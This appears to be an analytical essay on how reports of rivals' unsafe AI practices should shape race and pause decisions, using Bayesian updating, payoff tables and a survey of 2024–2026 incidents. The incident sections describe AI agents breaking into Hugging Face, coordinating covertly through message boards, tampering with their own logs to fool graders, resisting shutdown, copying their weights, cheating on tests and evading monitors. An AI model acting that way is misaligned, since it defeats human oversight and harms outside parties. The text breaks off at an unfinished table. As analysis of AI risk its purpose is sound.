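# How evidence of rivals' unsafe AI practices should affect development and race decisions

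## The question and the basic ideas

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence compete with one another, and so do the governments behind them. They are in a race when they gain by reaching more capable AI before others do. Racing puts pressure on competitors to cut back on precautions, which are steps that lower the chance of disaster but take time or money, such as testing a model, containing it during the tests, or waiting. Competitors may also learn that a rival's project is unsafe. For example, its model may have made an escape attempt, which is an action to get outside the computing environment or the limits its developer set, or the project may do very little testing. The question is how far such evidence should change anyone's decision to race.

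Suppose a developer is roughly level with a rival and learns that one of the rival's models tried to leave its test environment, and that the rival does little testing. The attempt hurt nobody. The developer can speed up so that the more careful company builds advanced AI first, carry on as before, slow down to check whether its own models do the same thing, or stop and hope that the rival stops too. Sensible people have defended all four options. They disagree partly because some are reacting to what the model did and others to how little the rival tests.

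### Two kinds of news

The escape attempt is mostly evidence that AI of this kind is hard to keep safe, whoever builds it. If the developer trains its models in a similar way, its own next model may try the same thing, and everyone's estimate of the risk should go up. The thin testing is evidence that this particular rival takes fewer precautions than others had thought. It has no bearing on whether the developer's own models are safe, but it does make an accident more likely if the rival gets ahead, so some people treat it as an argument for hurrying.

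One event often provides both kinds of evidence. A model escapes only if it tries to and its containment fails. The attempt is evidence about how such models behave, and the failure is evidence about the people who built and monitored the containment. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported both that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and that they were running under reduced safeguards. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counted the days without human monitoring as a failure of supervision, separate from the model's misalignment (its pursuit of aims its developer did not intend).

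How much weight each half deserves depends on why the model did it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* attributed the behaviour to goals that a model picks up when its training rewards success at tasks, and pointed to a similar incident at Anthropic, a competing company. If that explanation is right, carry-over (how far evidence about one developer's models should change estimates about another's) is high, because the leading developers all train models in much the same way.

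Even the direction of the update is debatable. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), a short post on an economics blog, lists three reactions to the July incident. The incident came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, which is a reason to worry more. But an inferior Chinese cyber-defence seems to have coped, and as far as anyone could tell no one was harmed, both reasons to worry less. The post calls the net effect indeterminate. That seems fair if the aim is a single level of worry, but a developer deciding how fast to move can still use the separate reactions, because how often models break out is a different quantity from how much damage they do when they succeed.

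### Who decides, and what they can decide

Companies decide what to do with their own models. Governments deal with other governments and set the terms on which companies work. Pace is one of six choices, and it gets most of the attention.

| Decision | For a company | For a government |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | When to start the next large training run, and how large to make it | Whether to subsidise, cap or halt training |
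| Release | Whether to sell a finished model or keep it inside the company | Whether to license or forbid its sale |
| Precautions | How much testing, containment and delay to pay for | Which of these to require |
| Warning others | Whether to tell rivals and officials what went wrong | Whether to share what it knows with other states, including hostile ones |
| Agreement | Whether to join a common standard or a conditional pause | Whether to seek a treaty, and with what inspections |
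| Coercion | Whether to sue a rival or cut off its supplies | Whether to use export controls, threats or sabotage |

Several of these came up within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported a decision about pace, made after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that days later six AI companies joined President Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read its terms as permission to press ahead while the companies policed themselves. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president turned down agreement with China despite progress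 at a summit with Xi Jinping. On coercion, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) modelled the United States and China and found that cooperation gives the most economic growth, yet each side does best by sabotaging the other.

The developer can combine these decisions, so it has more options in the plain case than the four above. For example, it could keep its pace, move staff from new features to containment, and tell the rival what it has found.

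### How much a piece of news should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The prior probability is the estimate before the news arrives, and the posterior probability is the estimate after it. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, even alarming evidence should not change how likely we think the hypothesis is.

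Suppose the developer assigns a 20% probability to the hypothesis that models of this kind are hard to contain. It knows the rival is careless and gives its models many opportunities to attempt an escape, so it estimates that an attempt there had an 80% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The ratio of these chances is 2, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4 and the probability rises to 33%. If the same attempt happened at a company known for its care, the two chances might be 40% and 5%. The ratio would then be 8, so the odds would rise to 8:4 and the probability to 67%.

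The figures are invented, but they show how the rival's carelessness partly explains the escape attempt, which makes the attempt weaker evidence that the technology itself is dangerous. A developer that learns of both at once should not treat them as independent warnings. It also matters how the news got out, because a project that looks hard for escape attempts will find more of them, and one that publishes its findings will look worse than one that doesn't. A published report can therefore even be a sign of care.

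### Two games

The best decision depends on what the rival does as well as on the estimated danger. Game theory models this by listing each side's choices and assigning each side a payoff for every combination. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice. This makes the outcome stable, though it may not be good for anyone.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, presents a small model of this kind. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them will be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. If both choose the same pace, each has an even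 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, which represents an accident that harms every competitor, not only the one that caused it.

The model applies equally well to two companies. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a side that races alone wins three times out of four. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. If only one races, it expects 8 minus the shared cost, and its opponent expects 4 minus the shared cost. If both race, each expects 6 minus the shared cost. With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the developer's first and the rival's second.

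| Shared cost 1 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Developer races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. A promise to hold back is of little use, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep its word.

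Raise the shared cost to 4 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared cost 4 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. If the rival races, the developer still does better to race, getting 2 rather than 0. But if the rival holds back, the developer now does better to hold back too, getting 6 rather than 4. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both sides race and one where both hold back. Both sides prefer the second, but neither is confident that the other will hold back.

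*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the customary names for the two payoffs that distinguish these games. The reward is what each side gets when both cooperate, and the temptation is what a side gets by defecting against a cooperator. The temptation is larger than the reward in the prisoner's dilemma and smaller in the assurance game. With these numbers, racing alone adds 2 to a side's payoff before the shared cost is subtracted, so the game changes when that cost passes 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn against reading much into the particular numbers in such tables, since the order of the payoffs determines the game.

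There may be no dilemma when the risk is very low. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely earn 59 each over the whole race, while two who always cut corners earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong. Mutual safety becomes the better result for both only when the risk of losing everything passes about 13%.

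Some heads of AI companies describe the race as an assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, a firm keeps developing when risk is low, whatever its rival does, but when risk is high it wants to stop only if its rival stops too. The executives' remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do, because they can say this without having to act on it.

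### What each kind of news changes in the tables

News about the technology raises the shared cost, and a large enough increase turns the first table into the second, provided both sides believe the news. Abraham and her co-authors assume that the two countries have the same information. If only the developer has heard the news, the rival still faces the payoffs in the first table and will race. This is one reason a company can benefit from warning a competitor.

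News about the rival affects trust, which in these models is the probability one side gives to the other being willing to stop. In the assurance game, holding back makes sense only if the developer has enough trust. With the RAND payoffs, the minimum is the extra 2 from racing alone divided by the shared cost, which works out to 50% when the shared cost is 4 and 25% when it is 8. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also argues, without figures, that the wider the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one, the less certain a state has to be that the other is cooperating.

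In the plain case, the developer starts with a shared cost of 4 and 60% trust, and it holds back. If a report that the rival is careless only lowers its trust to 30%, it should race. If the report also raises its estimate of the shared cost to 8, 30% trust is enough and it should keep holding back. The same report can therefore justify either choice, depending on which estimate it changes more. Testing little is also different from being unwilling to stop. A company may test little because it has never seen a reason to worry, and such a company might be quite easy to persuade.

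The RAND model makes the questionable assumption that once the rival races, the shared cost falls on both sides whatever the developer does. The size of that cost therefore doesn't affect the developer's decision, and racing is better by exactly 2 in the right-hand column of both tables. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a similar reason. In its model, waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, so even the prospect of an enormous one deters no one from deploying.

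Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume otherwise in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, and a state that pauses to work on safety can still win, though with a lower chance. They put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if a racing state wins. For two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing and a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning, their formulas give two thresholds. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival once it judges the catastrophe to be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, it prefers to pause even while the rival races. Whether the second threshold exists depends on a factual question, namely whether one project's restraint makes anyone safer while another project is still racing.

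## What escape attempts by earlier models show

The term "escape attempt" covers very different events. It can describe a model breaking out of a practice environment because a tester told it to, or a model breaking into another company's servers against its instructions.

Two scales are useful for grading each case. The first is how much the model was prompted to escape. In an instructed case, someone told the model to escape. In a provoked case, nobody did, but the test pushed the model toward escaping, for example by setting a task that it could not finish within the rules. In an unprompted case, the attempt arose during ordinary work. The second scale is whether the systems involved were simulated or real.

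When a model is instructed to escape, the attempt mostly measures its ability. Developers can learn from it how strong their containment has to be, but very little about whether a model would try to escape without being told to. A simulated attempt is weaker evidence than a real one because the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

### Laboratory tests in 2024 and 2025

The early cases came from tests designed to elicit them. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave several models a goal and let them find documents saying that a new model was about to replace them. In about 2% of runs, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The server did not exist, so no weights were transferred. In 2025 Palisade Research, another testing group, gave models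 a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it.

Researchers provoked all of this behaviour in simulations, and the companies have long since replaced the models. The drop from 79 to 7 suggests that much of the resistance came from o3 treating the maths problems as the more important instruction. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, still had no evidence of models spontaneously underperforming on purpose or copying themselves, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of its findings by the law firm CMS.

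### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI traced the July 2026 break-in to a training run on 8 May, in which an agent (a model that works through a task by itself using software tools) had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a database file, used the same service to leave a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through the service. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet.

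People at OpenAI saw parts of this. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board again, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package service. Security staff closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

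The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that on 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a new message board to ask for help. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one.

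The agents wanted a passing score. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the named flaw, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task. But they had read the designers' paper and believed that a grader would check their records to see how they had obtained the string. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting the strings they already had.

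METR looked at 533 agents that were already on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to be useful and tended to help other agents. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the others could learn from them. OpenAI described one agent that stopped, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". A few agents refused to take part, and some that joined objected to particular tactics.

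The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to discover the full extent of the incident.

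Some agents also tried to falsify the evidence. At least 20% of those in METR's data showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Wherever METR could see a motive, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, not people. That is mildly reassuring about their aims, but the techniques would work equally well on a human reading the records.

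OpenAI attributes this behaviour to training. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased, which OpenAI attributes to training that taught models to work in teams.

METR's report is limited as evidence. OpenAI set the period under review, and the seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that these assistants often adopted the point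 of view of the agent they were reading about.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to use only the named flaw. The attack was provoked, because the tasks were impossible, and its targets were real.

### Other cases from 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, during a routine hacking test. AISI had run the test 122 times across several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The security firm Red Sky Alliance points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they exceeded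 the limits of their task but did not break out of the test environment. AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found a more damaging case, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public code library and 15 real systems ran it within an hour.

On 20 September, weeks after OpenAI had announced tighter isolation, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The escape led OpenAI to pause training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that monitoring detected the behaviour and that the pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new containment. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to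 communicate between isolated tasks. Because OpenAI instructed the models to make these attempts, the results show what they are capable of but not whether they are inclined to escape.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports another set of instructed tests, in simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach). Researchers told models to escape while a second AI system monitored their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the figures for the weakest sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT and less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. If its refusal rate was the same in every sandbox, about one in six of its runs in the weakest one ended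 in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

| Case | What brought it about | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo and Palisade tests, 2024–25 | Provoked by the design of the test | Simulated |
| OpenAI training runs, May 2026 | Provoked by accident, through tasks with missing files | Real |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Provoked by impossible hacking tasks | Real |
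| AISI hacking test, July 2026 | Provoked by a hacking task with open internet access | Real |
| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | Not instructed; provocation unclear | Real |
| AISI sandbox tests, December 2026 | Instructed | Simulated |

An unprompted escape attempt on real systems would be the most informative evidence, and only the September case might qualify. The May cases come close because they involved missing files, which also happens in ordinary work.

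### How far one case should move an estimate

Someone might assign a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that current training methods produce models that evade limits when doing so helps with their task. If an unprompted escape attempt has a 60% chance of turning up when the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 6. Observing an attempt would then raise the odds to 6 to 4 and the probability to 60%.

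A provoked attempt may be just as likely if the hypothesis is true. But it is also fairly likely if the hypothesis is false, say 40%, because enough pressure can make even a well-behaved model break a rule. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. An instructed attempt might succeed equally often either way, in which case it would not change the estimate.

| Kind of attempt | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
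|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Provoked | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Instructed | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |

These chances are invented, and the ratio can differ from one provoked case to another. A 40% chance for soundly trained models seems about right for cheating on an impossible test. It seems too high for the July incident, in which hundreds of agents broke into an outside company and kept going after recognising that they shouldn't. If soundly trained models would do that 15% of the time under the same pressure, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 50%.

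Several cases count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Three independent provoked attempts would raise the estimate from 20% to about 46%. But the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model reading the same messages, so they are much closer to one observation than to 700.

The number of runs also affects how much a single incident shows. A model that misbehaves on average only once in 50,000 runs would still have a 94% chance of misbehaving at least once in a review of 141,006 runs, so finding one case does little to distinguish a model that misbehaves often from one that rarely does. AISI's result, 10 out of 122 runs, is much harder to explain as a rare failure.

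### Whether testers provoked or misread the behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were quick to see human traits in their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and had no clear theory of what would count as language. The paper finds the same weaknesses in studies of AI deception and calls for proper controls and more careful wording.

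This is a good criticism of the laboratory tests, where researchers wrote the scenario and then interpreted the result. It applies less to the July break-in, which nobody designed and which left intruders on another company's servers. How we describe the agents' mental states also matters little here, because the hypothesis is about what models do when a limit keeps them from finishing a task, and it can be true even if they want nothing.

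The claim about provocation is better supported. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. The break-in might not have happened if the tasks had been solvable.

People often set impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI did it with the spreadsheet in May, and AISI did it with a misconfigured hacking test that had no solution. In AISI's test, the model kept trying to cheat and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. A developer can't promise that every customer request will be possible, so a model that behaves well only when it can succeed is still a problem.

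Observers can also misread a model's behaviour as more innocent than it was. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR's transcripts showed that agents had recognised the attack as out of bounds.

### Whether a repair removes the tendency

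Developers usually repair a fault once they find it, so an old case may seem irrelevant. OpenAI, for example, now trains models to stop and report a broken task, and to distrust instructions from other agents. It says its current monitoring would have caught the July activity more than a day before the break-in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

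Some of these repairs close a route, some make it more likely that a person or a monitor will notice an attempt, and some change the model. Closing a route can achieve little because it doesn't change the model's tendency to attempt escape. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, and agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls won't be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

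OpenAI's most impressive figure comes from a test it built to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is close to the controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues wanted, and it shows that the setting has a large effect, which is good news for customers. But the model still has the tendency, because the behaviour returns when those instructions and software are removed. If the rate had been one run in a hundred, a hundredfold drop would make it one in ten thousand, and a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once would still expect a few cases.

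Retraining is the only one of these repairs that could remove the tendency to cheat, but it could also remove only the cheating that the grader detects. A model penalised for detected cheating can improve its score by cheating less or by cheating in ways the grader doesn't detect, and both produce the same improvement on that grader's tests. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning, which helps keep that reasoning free of this problem as a source of evidence.

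To tell the difference, a developer has to test the repaired model in situations unlike those used in the repair, preferably ones the model can't recognise as tests. This is getting harder. In one study, AISI found that all the models it examined could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to. In the December work, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less its written reasoning reveals. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on that work, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Verma (2026) points out in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same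 as Controlling Them* that nobody can contain or control what they can't detect.

A clean record after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair removed the tendency. Suppose we think the repair is equally likely to have removed the tendency or only hidden it. If a hidden tendency would still produce a clean record 70% of the time, a clean record raises the probability of removal from 50% to only 59%.

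OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. The company suspended access, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited use. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since then. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The model's good record came from closely supervised internal use, while the break-in came from a test environment without the same protection.

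### Whether later models are different

OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind most of the July attack, and nobody will deploy it. A developer deciding what to do now is concerned with the next model, which may behave better. There is some evidence for this. Mythos 5.2 refused most of the requests to escape. In earlier tests, AISI found that two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, though it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

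Later models are also more capable, which has the opposite effect. Mythos 5.2 tried to escape in a minority of its runs, but when it did, it evaded the monitor at least three times as often as earlier models. DERWENT's result was lower than Mythos 5.2's, so the trend isn't perfectly steady. Reassuring evidence also goes out of date. At the end of 2025, AISI correctly stated that it had seen no spontaneous self-copying or deliberate underperformance, but within seven months agents were breaking into real companies.

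Old cases become weaker evidence as models change, though how fast depends on what has changed. The hypothesis is about training methods, so if the next model comes from the same methods with more computing power, most of the July evidence still applies. If the developer has stopped rewarding success on tasks regardless of how the model achieved it, much less of the evidence applies. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning and might be the last one we get. If Cotra is right, waiting for a fresh case is a poor plan, because a newer model may leave less evidence to find.

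### Carry-over from one developer to another

A simple average puts a number on carry-over. Suppose an unprompted attempt at one company has raised the estimate for its methods from 20% to 60%. A second company thinks there is a 50% chance that its own methods share whatever fault the first company has. If they do, its estimate should also be 60%. If they don't, it should stay at 20%. The average is 40%:

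new estimate = (chance of a shared fault × 60%) + (chance of no shared fault × 20%)

The estimate for the second company is 30% if the chance of a shared fault is 25%, and 52% if that chance is 80%. Weak evidence has less effect, so the provoked attempt that raised the estimate for the first company from 20% to 27% raises the second's only to about 24%. The same calculation works for a company's own next model if we replace the chance that a rival shares the fault with the chance that the new training does.

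A failure seen in one company's model is more likely to appear in another's if the two were trained in similar ways. If both companies reward models for passing automatically graded tasks, for instance, both encourage shortcuts. The likelihood rises further when one developer copies another, such as by adopting its published methods or training on its models' output. Knowing the cause of a failure also helps, because a failure traced to a common practice applies to everyone who follows it, while an unexplained one could be due to a single company's unusual set-up.

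Incidents in 2026 suggest that a safety problem found at one leading AI company probably exists at the others. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described its incident, which involved models from two competing companies, as one of several across the sector. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR also mentions that other companies' agents improvised message boards, one of the odder features of the OpenAI case.

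An incident is weaker evidence about other companies' models when its causes were local. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes Meta's case, in which a model under development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. The misconfiguration is not evidence about anyone else's containment, though other companies' models may well act the same way if given such access. In the OpenAI case, the company states that the research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. The model may have picked up part of the habit then, so a company whose training environment never had such a gap has less reason to expect the same behaviour.

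A developer can replace some of this guesswork by testing its own models. Suppose it estimates from carry-over that its model has a 40% chance of having the fault. It then runs a test that would reveal the fault 80% of the time, and finds nothing. Its estimate should fall to about 12%. If the test would reveal the fault only 30% of the time, perhaps because the model can recognise it as a test, the estimate should fall only to 32%.

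## How to tell whether another project takes few precautions

A developer sees most of a rival's project from outside. It can read what the rival publishes, run the models the rival releases, and hear from former staff or intelligence agencies. Very little of this shows directly how much care the rival takes.

### Poor results, missing precautions and missing publication

People call a company careless when its models behave badly, when it skips precautions such as testing or containment, or when it takes those precautions and tells nobody. Only skipping precautions is careless, but it is also the hardest of the three to see from outside, so observers tend to infer it from bad behaviour or silence.

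A model's bad behaviour is weak evidence that its developer takes few precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded Anthropic highest of nine companies on safety practices, yet Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July hacking test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports another AISI study, in which all five models cheated on hacking tasks without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that reads the records can miss cases. Since every model cheated, the result is mainly evidence about the technology rather than about any one company's precautions.

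A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can also mislead, because it may reflect a model's lack of skill rather than its developer's precautions. In July 2026, AISI and the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that it was weak at hacking because of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output.

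### What companies publish, and how outsiders grade it

A safety framework is a company's published promise to test for certain dangers and to respond in stated ways if it finds them. A system card describes the tests on one model, but covers only what the company chose to report. Four of the nine companies in the Index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) have not published a framework. Even the published frameworks rarely give numerical thresholds, so an outsider can hardly tell when a company has broken its own rules.

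A company can also look worse than its rivals because it disclosed more. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models, and it said that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The companies that didn't share this information may do the same or worse.

The Index is the broadest of the outside ratings. Seven experts judged companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The three failing grades went to companies in three different countries, xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

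The Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. Some of its indicators make the distinction harder to draw. One is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can fail both and still contain its models well. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three got an F for governance.

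SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, examines published frameworks in more detail. Its ratings can compare the quality of companies' plans, but they don't measure whether companies follow them. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence in its own framework grades, so agreement between the two ratings is not much stronger evidence than one rating alone.

### Tests on released models

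Testing a released model avoids relying on the company's word. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

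These figures are useful for choosing a model, but they are a poor guide to a company's precautions. Google also made Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Google's safety rules presumably did not differ eightfold between the two models. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in material the agents had to read. The results also do not divide neatly by country or by type of release. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) put open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst cheaters, but the two worst were closed American models.

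Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate was 4.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order near the top is therefore uncertain, though the margins of error are too small to account for a rate of 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models took the first four places. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it would be good for someone else to repeat the test. Outsiders can reanalyse the data Gray Swan publishes, but they can't rerun the test because the company keeps the items private so that developers can't train on them.

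US government evaluations of Chinese models look more closely at safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a mixture:

| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
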